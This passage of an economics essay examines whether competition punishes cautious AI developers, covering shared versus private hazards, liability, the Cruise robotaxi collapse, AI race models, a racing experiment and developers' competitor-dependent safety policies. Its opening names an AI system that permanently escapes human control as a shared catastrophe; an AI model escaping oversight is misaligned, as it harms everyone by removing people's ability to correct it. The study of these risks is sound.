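All of this assumes that the cautious actor survives the bold one's failure. It would survive a fraud at the invoice firm, but it might not survive the worst AI accidents. If an AI system helped terrorists start a pandemic, or permanently escaped human control, the developer's careful rivals would suffer along with everyone else.

Let h_p be the private part of the hazard, which destroys only the bold actor, and h_s the shared part, which destroys everyone. On average, the bold group grows at g + s − h_p − h_s and the cautious group at g − h_s. The gap is

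d = s − h_p

The shared hazard doesn't affect the bolder actor's relative advantage, however large the hazard is. With s at 0.2 and an entirely shared hazard of 0.1, there is a 37% chance that anybody is left after ten years. If anybody is, a cautious group that began with half the market now has 12% of it. Competition no longer rewards care, because a shared disaster destroys the cautious group along with the bolder one.

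Caution may still be worthwhile, since fewer bold actors probably mean a smaller chance of disaster. Everyone shares that benefit, though only cautious actors give up growth for it. Many accidents will harm partly the firm responsible and partly everyone else. If bold firms have a growth advantage of 0.05 and a total hazard of 0.1, cautious firms gain share only if more than half of that hazard is private, meaning it falls on the bold firms alone.

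Shared harm can also lead firms to police each other. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect all their plants, because a serious accident at one could turn the public and regulators against the rest.

### Making the loss private

Courts can make a firm pay for harm to others. A bold firm worth $1 billion might have a 1% yearly chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. The damage would average $100 million a year, a tenth of the firm's value. If the firm had to insure itself for the full amount, the premium would lower its growth by about 10 percentage points a year, assuming it would otherwise have reinvested the money. A safer firm would pay a lower premium, which would give it a growth advantage.

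*Limited liability*, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they have invested, removes most of that effect. If the firm has no insurance, the accident bankrupts it, its shareholders lose $1 billion, and the victims bear the other $9 billion. The accident then adds only 0.01 to the firm's hazard. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers also have limited capital, and they have few past AI disasters to base premiums on. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American law on nuclear accidents, requires operators to carry insurance but caps what they owe.

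No court could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed society. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has therefore proposed punitive damages for smaller AI accidents that could easily have become uninsurable disasters. The firm would then pay part of the cost of such a disaster while it still can.

A government can also close a firm or withdraw its permit before anyone has proved how much harm it did. Such orders add directly to the private hazard. If bold firms have an advantage of 0.2 and accidents give them a private hazard of 0.05, the government would have to close about one in seven of them every year to stop the group from gaining share. If regulators closed cautious firms just as often, the closures would cancel out of the comparison, as shared disasters do. Fines are weaker unless they are large enough to threaten a firm's survival. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance stayed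 in business after more than $4 billion in American penalties.

### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023, California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco at all hours. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owned Waymo. Cruise expanded more boldly. It ran up to 300 cars in the city at night, while Waymo had about 250 there in total, and Cruise was also moving quickly into other cities. Within days of the decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet.

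On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over. On October 24, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the dragging. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. In November it recalled 950 cars and its chief executive resigned, and in December it laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on them.

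The fines came to only about $2 million, but the business failed because it lost its permits, its reputation and finally its owner's support. Waymo kept its permits, so most of the harm fell on the failed company rather than on the rest of the industry. Waymo also lost its closest competitor.

Waymo had 4,000 cars by October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Collins, 2026) adds that it operated in 15 American cities and had just borrowed $5 billion. State figures in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that September, about 357,000 a week. Its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so its size doesn't show that the business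 is profitable.

The Cruise case shows that one accident can remove a leading bold firm within months while a more careful competitor goes on to grow, but it doesn't show that caution made the difference. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, four years before Cruise was founded, and may have had better technology. Waymo's parent, Alphabet, could afford losses more easily than Cruise's parent, GM, which was also dealing with a strike and an expensive move to electric cars. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had been more open with officials. It was also unlucky, since a human driver caused the first collision. Waymo has also had accidents and recalls, and survived them.

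One failure is too little evidence for a precise estimate of the hazard that bold robotaxi companies face. Cruise had carried the public in driverless cars for a little under two years. One failure in two years suggests a hazard of 0.5 a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8. At the bottom of that range, a growth advantage of only 0.02 a year would be enough for bold companies to gain share. Even this range doesn't account for selection bias, since people study Cruise because it failed. Uber's self-driving unit has a similar history. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and Uber sold the unit in December 2020. A proper estimate would also have to count the companies that took similar risks and never had a serious accident.

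## Whether cautious actors stay cautious when they fall behind

In the growth models, a cautious actor stays cautious however much share it loses, but real managers may give up caution as they fall behind. Suppose the owners of the cautious invoice firm will dismiss its reviewers once its market share falls from 50% to 45%. With a growth gap of 0.044, that happens after about four and a half years. Both firms then grow at the same rate, and the shares stay at 45% and 55%. Neither firm would then be checking payments, but someone who looked only at the shares would conclude that caution had done the firm little harm. If the owners see the loss coming, they may dismiss the reviewers before the firm has lost any share.

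Economists study such decisions with race models, in which competitors choose how much risk to take. They usually look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own choice.

### A small lead leaves little room for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

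A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 0.1, a team gains ten times as much by dropping all its precautions as it could ever gain from superior skill.

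Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ (delta). To win, the second team must cut its safety to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then receive about s − Δ, compared with s · (1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s · e is no larger than Δ, so the leader can choose a safety level of

s = Δ / e

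up to the maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% chance of disaster, but one that is only 0.2 ahead accepts an 80% chance. The leader drops most of its precautions without ever falling behind, just because a rival is close.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the greatest risks. A team with capability x chooses s = x / (en − e + 1), where n is the number of teams. If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose s = μ / (en). The table gives the model's chance of disaster when enmity is 1.

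| Teams and importance of skill | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 5 teams, μ = 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. At a μ of 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

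Information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Emery-Xu's later *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* finds that public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge, because teams that learn they are far apart in capability compete less. The exception is a highly decisive race, where a slight advantage almost guarantees victory. Armstrong and colleagues' model fits this exception because the highest score always wins.

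### Racing at an expected loss

A cautious competitor may also conclude that its caution no longer protects anyone. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) models players who each choose how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, but a catastrophe destroys everyone if the loosest player goes past some unknown limit. Being stricter than its rivals therefore lowers a player's chance of winning without reducing the danger. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of restriction, and the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last.

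This result depends on the assumption that only the least restricted firm creates danger. If every firm's AI could cause a separate disaster, one firm's restrictions would still lower the total risk. For example, the invoice firm's reviewers stop frauds against its clients whatever the rival does.

Polborn finds that two is the worst number of competitors, because with more of them a little extra recklessness is less likely to change who wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a University of Chicago paper he co-wrote a year later, reaches the opposite result. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes a disaster more likely. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects to be worse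 off when AGI arrives.

In a 2026 article by the University of Chicago Harris School, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

A toy race, much simpler than the Chicago model, shows how this works. Each firm puts a fraction *a* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it wins, its AI causes a disaster with probability *a*. A working AI earns the winner 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1. A firm that put everything into speed would reach AGI at a rate of 0.1 a year, and firms discount future payoffs by 10% a year. Solving for the Nash equilibrium gives these figures:

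| Firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Chance of disaster if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | +0.14 | 23.2% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 26.7% | −0.12 | 27.3% |

With five firms, each has a one-in-five chance of winning, which isn't enough to make up for a 27% chance of disaster. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on would face nearly the same danger with no chance of the prize. Its expected payoff would fall from −0.12 to −0.27, so each firm stays in.

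### When extra resources make a race safer

The last column of the table has the same pattern as the Chicago model. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk of disaster when there are few firms and raise it when there are many.

In the toy race, the effect of extra resources depends on what firms expect from AGI. With two firms, each expects to benefit when AGI arrives. Extra resources bring that day closer, so a firm loses less by going a little slower and more safely. With five firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives and can improve its position only by winning. Extra resources bring that expected loss closer too, so each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed.

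A government that limits every developer's computing power could therefore make a race between two firms slightly more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The Chicago economists also find that a firm can benefit from credibly promising to go slowly, because its rivals should respond by slowing down too. Similarly, a publicly funded project that puts safety first could make private firms more cautious.

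Jensen and colleagues give another reason cheap computing power can help or harm. In their model, safety becomes harder to achieve as performance improves, at a rate set by θ. Suppose performance grows with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and safety does the same when performance is held fixed. If a developer doubles the computing power spent on each, safety rises by 19% when θ is 0.5. When θ is 1.5, safety falls by 16%, because the improvement in performance reduces safety by more than the extra computing power raises it.

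They also consider subsidizing a single developer. A large enough subsidy can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy, however, can increase the danger. Even helping the more safety-conscious developer often backfires if it is only somewhat more careful than its rivals.

### Does greater danger stop the race?

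Economists disagree about whether a greater danger would make firms stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms can race forever if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies a "suicide region", where firms deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss, even when the possible catastrophe is human extinction. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The papers disagree mostly about how much the winner gains and whether rivals would slow down if one of them did.

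Competition can also make firms wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI product now or test it privately first. If their products are likely to share flaws, each firm can learn from the other's release. When private tests are poor, both may wait, hoping the other goes first, even if they would earn more in total by releasing now. But if the first firm to release gains a large market share and private tests are good, both may release too early. A cautious invoice firm could let its rival find out which payments fraudsters target, if its clients wait.

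### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each played a company racing against one other participant to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each that round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

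But a winner could lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at the 10% maximum, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The results did not support either of the predictions the researchers had made before collecting the data: that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, would affect their choices.

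The difference between the 10% group and the others is only just statistically significant, and it could be due to differences in who took part. The researchers added the 10% group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the groups aren't significant.

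The strongest result is that people responded to their opponent. Players who had chosen Safe in the last round were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had chosen Unsafe than if their opponent had also chosen Safe. The opponent's Unsafe choice raised the odds by about 83%, which would turn a 50% chance into 65%. The regression the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own average level of risk-taking, found an effect less than half as large on the log odds, with a p-value of 0.057. Part of the apparent response may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

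The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, as the title claims, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. The p-value was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect is reversed, and players further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers didn't plan these comparisons in advance, and even their full regression explains little of the variation in choices (pseudo-R² = 0.04).

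They also built an evolutionary model with four strategies. One always plays Safe, and another always plays Unsafe. The other two start with Safe and Unsafe respectively, then copy the opponent's last move. Simulated players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and the selection intensity sets how reliably they do so.

With strong selection, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at the 90% maximum, but real people chose it more than half the time. In the best fit, selection is so weak that a player comparing two strategies switches to one that earns 50 units more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Players also try random strategies fairly often. An equal mix of the four strategies would play Unsafe exactly half the time, so any model close to random would fit the data fairly well. The good fit is therefore little evidence that people learned which strategies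 earned the most.

### From a £2 prize to a company

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that competitors take more risks when their rivals do, but we can't use the size of the effect to predict how a company would behave. Participants played about ten rounds against a stranger, with no customers, regulators or employees to object. A company's managers may feel much more pressure because billions of dollars are at stake, or much less because a board and a safety team must approve their decisions.

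Only winners in the experiment could suffer a setback, so a player could avoid the danger by staying slightly behind, whereas a real company that cuts corners can have an accident even if it is losing. The experiment also left out the main danger in the Chicago model, which is that one player's choices could cause a disaster for others. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition increases risk-taking. A better test would compare people who race with people who develop the same technology alone.

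### The race to the top

Competition might also make firms safer. Amodei describes how his "race to the top" works through hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar influence.

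He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. A cautious company that falls behind would therefore lose some of its ability to improve other companies. But if safety helps it hire, it is less likely to fall behind.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy a cautious developer's safety measures. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies later added filters to block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had such frameworks by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish such plans.

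Governments, as well as recruits and customers, influenced AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Publishing a framework is also fairly easy. Anthropic says it could maintain its current safeguards on its own, but that the stronger ones it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. Companies may copy one another's practices while the safety tax is low and stop when it becomes high.

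They may also copy mainly what buyers notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage developers to prevent many kinds of accident, since a reliable product sells better, but that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes. It cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A client of the invoice firm notices a stolen payment but can't easily notice that a developer has spent too little on preventing a disaster that has never happened.

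### Promises that depend on competitors

Safety policies are some of the best evidence of how developers expect to behave under pressure. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund report that the second version went further and left Anthropic the option of lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

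OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said that it would announce any such change, that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that its safeguards would remain stronger than the other developer's.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 because it expected to fall behind, though it had not yet done so. It kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, has not yet arisen.

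The July version also makes some of Anthropic's caution depend on its rivals:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary.
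- If one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment resembles the leader's choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader takes more safety precautions when its lead is bigger. The third puts the race to the top in writing, but only for safeguards that burden Anthropic no more than they burden its rival. Anthropic says it may also pause in other cases, and its six-week delay in November shows that it will accept some disadvantage without waiting for competitors.

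These conditions may be realistic, but they make promises less useful for slowing a race. In the Chicago model, rivals respond to a commitment only if they believe it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the old policy was binding. Rivals who remember how that policy changed have less reason to slow down in response to the next promise.

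A strict promise can also weaken the evidence it depends on. Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think admitting the constraints is better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow, but worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

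## How fast markets reward efficient firms and punish costly principles

The faster higher costs turn into lost business, the harder it is for a cautious firm to keep its policy. Economists have often assumed that competition soon drives out any firm whose principles raise its costs.

Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets favour well-adapted firms even if nobody plans well. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, although none of them knew about the petrol. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. He wrote that a firm that behaves otherwise will lose resources and can survive only if someone keeps adding more from outside.

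Alchian set a lower bar for survival, since a firm only had to make a profit, not the highest possible one. Suppose the cautious invoice firm would have a 12% profit margin without reviewers, and the reviewers cost 5% of revenue. Its remaining 7% margin passes Alchian's test, but by Friedman's reasoning it should still lose ground to a rival that makes 12% and uses the money to expand. The economist Sidney Winter objected in the 1960s that this works only if profitable firms do expand and keep doing whatever made them profitable.

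### Inefficient firms survive in large numbers

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which they would not if markets quickly removed the inefficient ones. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. With a selection intensity of 1, a gap that large would shrink the less productive plant's share of a two-plant market from half to a tenth in a little over three years.

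Productivity varies widely between firms in other countries too. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) compares manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it. Some of this gap reflects differences in equipment, since output per worker doesn't account for machinery.

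The productivity gap between firms narrows where customers can easily change supplier. In 2004, Syverson studied ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly to travel far, so each area has its own market. He found that average productivity was higher and the least efficient plants were mostly missing where construction was dense and builders had several plants within reach.

### What a 10% deficit costs in growth

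Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, find that American businesses respond less to their own productivity than they used to, even though productivity now varies more between businesses. The manufacturing evidence comes from census records of plants between 1981 and 2010. The economists compared each plant's productivity with its industry's average, then measured the change in its employment over the following year, counting a closure as the loss of every job. They adjusted for the size of the plant and its owner, the state and the business cycle.

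Among high-tech plants owned by young firms (those less than five years old), plants one standard deviation more productive than average grew 9 percentage points faster per year in the 2000s. Among plants owned by mature firms, the difference was 3 points. One standard deviation here means about 50% more output from the same inputs. A 10% productivity deficit is roughly a quarter as large on a logarithmic scale, so it should reduce growth by about a quarter as much. The table applies this conversion to all the estimates.

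| Growth lost to a 10% deficit, in percentage points a year | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech plants, young firms | 3.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| High-tech plants, mature firms | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Other plants, young firms | 2.8 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Other plants, mature firms | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

For high-tech plants in the 2000s, these figures imply a selection intensity of a little over 0.2 at young firms and under 0.1 at mature ones. Suppose two new high-tech firms split a market evenly and one is 10% less efficient. If that firm's annual growth is 2.4 percentage points lower for the first five years and 0.8 points lower after that, it still has 44% of the market after twenty years. At 1990s rates it would have 40%.

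In high-tech manufacturing, plants' response to productivity fell by nearly half between the 1990s and the 2000s. Among young high-tech firms, the more productive plants' lead in equipment investment fell from 8 percentage points to about 3. Unproductive plants also became more likely to stay open. The most likely explanation is that hiring, firing or expanding became harder or more expensive, though the data don't show which.

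These estimates may overstate how much a lasting handicap slows a plant's growth. They compare plants of the same size, and small plants tend to grow faster than large ones at the same level of productivity, so a less efficient plant might shrink for some years and then settle at a smaller size. The estimates could also understate the effect, because an ordinary productivity gap fades by about a third each year. Managers have less reason to hire or dismiss people over a gap that will soon fade than over a safety policy that costs the same every year.

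### A loss that may happen only once

The four-country comparison suggests a much smaller penalty. Dosi and colleagues follow about 36,000 manufacturing firms with at least 20 employees from 2000 to 2007 and relate each firm's sales growth to its productivity in the same year and the year before. Leaving out the terms for the firm's average productivity, the year and its other fixed characteristics, the equation is

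g(t) = β₀ · π(t) + β₁ · π(t − 1)

where g is sales growth in log points and π (pi) is the logarithm of output per worker. In a typical industry, β₀ is about 0.2 and β₁ is about −0.2. Suppose a firm's productivity falls by 10% and stays there. Its sales growth is about 2 percentage points lower in the first year, but in the second year the two terms cancel and it grows at its old rate. The firm ends up about 2% smaller, which would lower a 50% share to 49.5%. By this estimate, a constant safety tax is a level cost.

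Changes in productivity account for 12–18% of the variation in firms' growth, averaged across the industries of each country, while the level of productivity accounts for 3% or less. Even the estimate for changes may be too high, because a firm that wins a large order without hiring anyone records higher sales and higher output per worker in the same year, even if it didn't win the order by being more efficient.

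The American census figures probably show a larger penalty partly because they include closures, which the four-country data can't reliably identify. They also separate out young firms, which respond most. Dosi and colleagues lack data on firms' ages, but they find that in Britain and the United States, productivity explains more of the growth of small and medium-sized firms than of large ones.

Neither result applies directly to a firm that becomes less efficient relative to its rival every year. If human approval makes the invoice firm 10% less efficient this year, 20% next year and 30% the year after, the firm falls another 10 points behind each year. Even by the four-country estimate, it would lose a little over 2 percentage points of growth every year. A safety measure whose relative cost rises as AI improves is therefore more dangerous to a firm than one whose relative cost stays constant,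 even in a market with weak selection.

### Where the cost goes instead

A less efficient firm may lose profit without losing much market share. In *Corporate performances and market selection*, Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010) study Italian and French manufacturers over about 15 years and find that more productive firms are clearly more profitable. Differences in productivity account for 35% of the variation in profit margins in the average Italian industry and 42% in the average French one.

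The link from productivity to growth is much weaker. Bottazzi and colleagues find that productivity explains less than 5% of the variation in growth in most industries. Their formula would give a higher figure, about 12% on average, which is still small. When they average the data over four or five years to remove short-term noise, the contribution falls to about 4%, and in roughly half of the industries they can't detect a link. Profitable firms don't grow much faster than unprofitable ones either, which is consistent with Winter's objection. Some owners keep the money, and others expand for reasons largely unrelated to their margins.

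A cautious firm whose owners accept lower profits could therefore keep its customers for a long time. Its managers would probably face shareholders' questions about profits well before they saw the firm lose market share.

Industry-wide figures can misrepresent how strongly markets favor efficient firms. In *Levels of structural change*, Heinrich, Yang and Dai (2020) study China between 1998 and 2014, when the economy was growing and changing unusually fast. They confirm most of the known relations between growth, productivity and wages at the industry level, but find that many of these disappear among individual firms.

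### Profit matters more than efficiency

Most of these studies measure productivity in money, which mixes a firm's efficiency with the prices it can charge. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separate the two by studying industries with data on both quantities and prices. These industries make simple products, such as concrete, sugar and ice, that differ little from plant to plant.

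"Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency: Selection on Productivity or Profitability?" finds that physically efficient plants tend to charge less, so measures based on revenue understate both their efficiency and how much it helps them survive. Demand affects survival even more. A plant with loyal or well-placed customers can stay open despite poor efficiency, because markets select for profit and efficiency is only one source of it.

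Suppose the cautious invoice firm handles 10% fewer invoices per employee but charges 11% more for each, because clients value the human check. It earns about the same revenue per employee as its rival, and the same profit if other costs are equal. If clients refuse to pay more, the 10% loss in revenue comes entirely out of its profit. Clients are more likely to pay extra for a measure that protects them than for one that protects strangers.

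The evidence on new firms is more mixed. In *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) follow a group of new American firms and find that productivity modestly improves their survival, while relative profitability has no significant effect. One possible reason is that many new firms lose money on purpose while they grow, so an early loss doesn't mean that the business is bad. They also find that selection is stronger in services and in industries with many competitors. Most companies that sell AI-based office work are in services, so estimates from manufacturing may understate how strong selection is among them.

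### Employers who pay for a prejudice

A less efficient firm usually doesn't want to be inefficient, but a firm with a principle chooses its handicap and may defend it. One of the closest measured cases is employment discrimination, although the preference there is a bad one. In *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), Gary Becker described employers who accept lower profits to avoid hiring people they dislike. A prejudiced employer might treat a woman who earns $20 an hour as if she cost $25, and so hire an equally productive man for $24, losing $4 an hour. Becker predicted that less prejudiced employers would hire the women, produce more cheaply and expand at the others' expense.

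In *Market Forces and Sex Discrimination* (2002), Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske used data on American manufacturing plants to test Becker's view that discrimination survives where competition is weak. If employers pay women less than their work is worth, plants that employ more women should be more profitable. The economists found this pattern among plants with a lot of market power but not among those with little, which fits Becker's view. They then checked whether the employers that seemed to discriminate grew more slowly or were sold over the next five years, and found little evidence of either.

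Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner reached a different result in *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2014), which follows new firms in Austria. Start-ups with very few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than those with a typical share. Many of the survivors later hired more women. Competition thus removed some discriminating firms and led others to change their behaviour.

If typical start-ups last eight years on average and prejudiced ones last 18 months less, or six and a half years, then with a constant risk of closure their yearly hazards are 0.125 and 0.154. The difference of about 0.03 is equivalent to a growth gap of about 3 percentage points a year between the two groups, close to the largest figures for young firms with a 10% deficit.

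The results are compatible if selection mainly affects young firms. An established manufacturer with loyal customers can pay for a prejudice out of its profits, but a start-up often has none. But neither study measures prejudice directly. A firm with few women may also have poor managers or an unusual product, and it could be failing for those reasons instead.

The Austrian result should concern a cautious start-up more than a large company. The comparison isn't exact, because a prejudiced employer gains nothing commercially from its higher wage bill, while a safety measure may prevent accidents or attract customers.

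### Investors who avoid tobacco, alcohol and gambling

Many pension funds, churches and universities refuse to own shares in companies they consider harmful. *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) estimates the cost of this by comparing American producers of alcohol, tobacco and gambling with similar companies. After adjusting for common kinds of risk, the "sin" companies' shares returned about 0.26 percentage points more a month, or roughly 3 percentage points more a year. Hong and Kacperczyk argue that so many investors avoid these shares that their price is low, which gives those who buy them a higher return. The companies also face lawsuits, and part of the extra return may be compensation for that risk.

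*Sin Stocks Revisited* (David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi, 2017) disputes this, showing that the extra return disappears after adjusting for two further characteristics. Sin companies tend to be very profitable and to invest cautiously in expansion, and other companies with these characteristics have also had high returns. An investor who avoids tobacco could therefore buy more shares in, say, a profitable, slow-growing soap maker, and might give up no return.

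The handicap is small even if Hong and Kacperczyk are right. Suppose the excluded companies make up 3% of the market. An investor who avoids them loses 3% of the 3-percentage-point return gap, or 0.09 points a year, which leaves the portfolio about 2% smaller after twenty years. If the same principle ruled out a third of the market, the investor would lose 1 point a year and the portfolio would be 18% smaller. The share of the market a principle rules out can therefore matter as much as the return lost on each excluded company. Similarly, a firm can afford expensive checks if it needs only a few.

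Investors who avoid companies on principle may also put those companies at a disadvantage. If sin shares are cheap, a tobacco company has to sell a larger stake in itself to raise the same amount of money. The AI industry depends heavily on new investment, so a large group of investors could slow the growth of reckless developers by refusing to fund them. The effect would be weak if a few rich investors without such scruples could provide all the money.

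### Why selection is slow

The simplest reason customers stay with a more expensive firm is that switching takes effort. Suppose a client pays the cautious invoice firm $20,000 a year and the rival charges 10% less. If moving the accounts costs $10,000 in staff time, the client needs five years to recover the cost, and it may sensibly stay. Many customers don't do the calculation. *Power to Choose?* (2017), by Ali Hortaçsu and colleagues, studied Texas households that could choose their electricity retailer. The electricity is the same whoever sells it, but households rarely looked for a better price, and when they did, they still favoured the company they had always used.

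In Hickey's model, clients occasionally reconsider their supplier, and the average time between reconsiderations determines how fast market shares change. If clients review their choice every three months instead of every three years, market shares change 12 times as fast.

Firms in the same industry also sell different products. Dosi and colleagues point out that a Fiat 500 doesn't compete with a Ferrari, although statisticians class them together. A company that finds a cheaper way to make small cars wins customers from other small-car makers, not from Ferrari. This may explain why changes in a firm's productivity predict its growth better than the level does. The level depends partly on which kind of car the firm makes, while an improvement helps it against its actual rivals. A cautious invoice firm could likewise specialize in hospitals or law firms, which have more to lose from a wrong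 payment, and leave the rest of the market to its rival.

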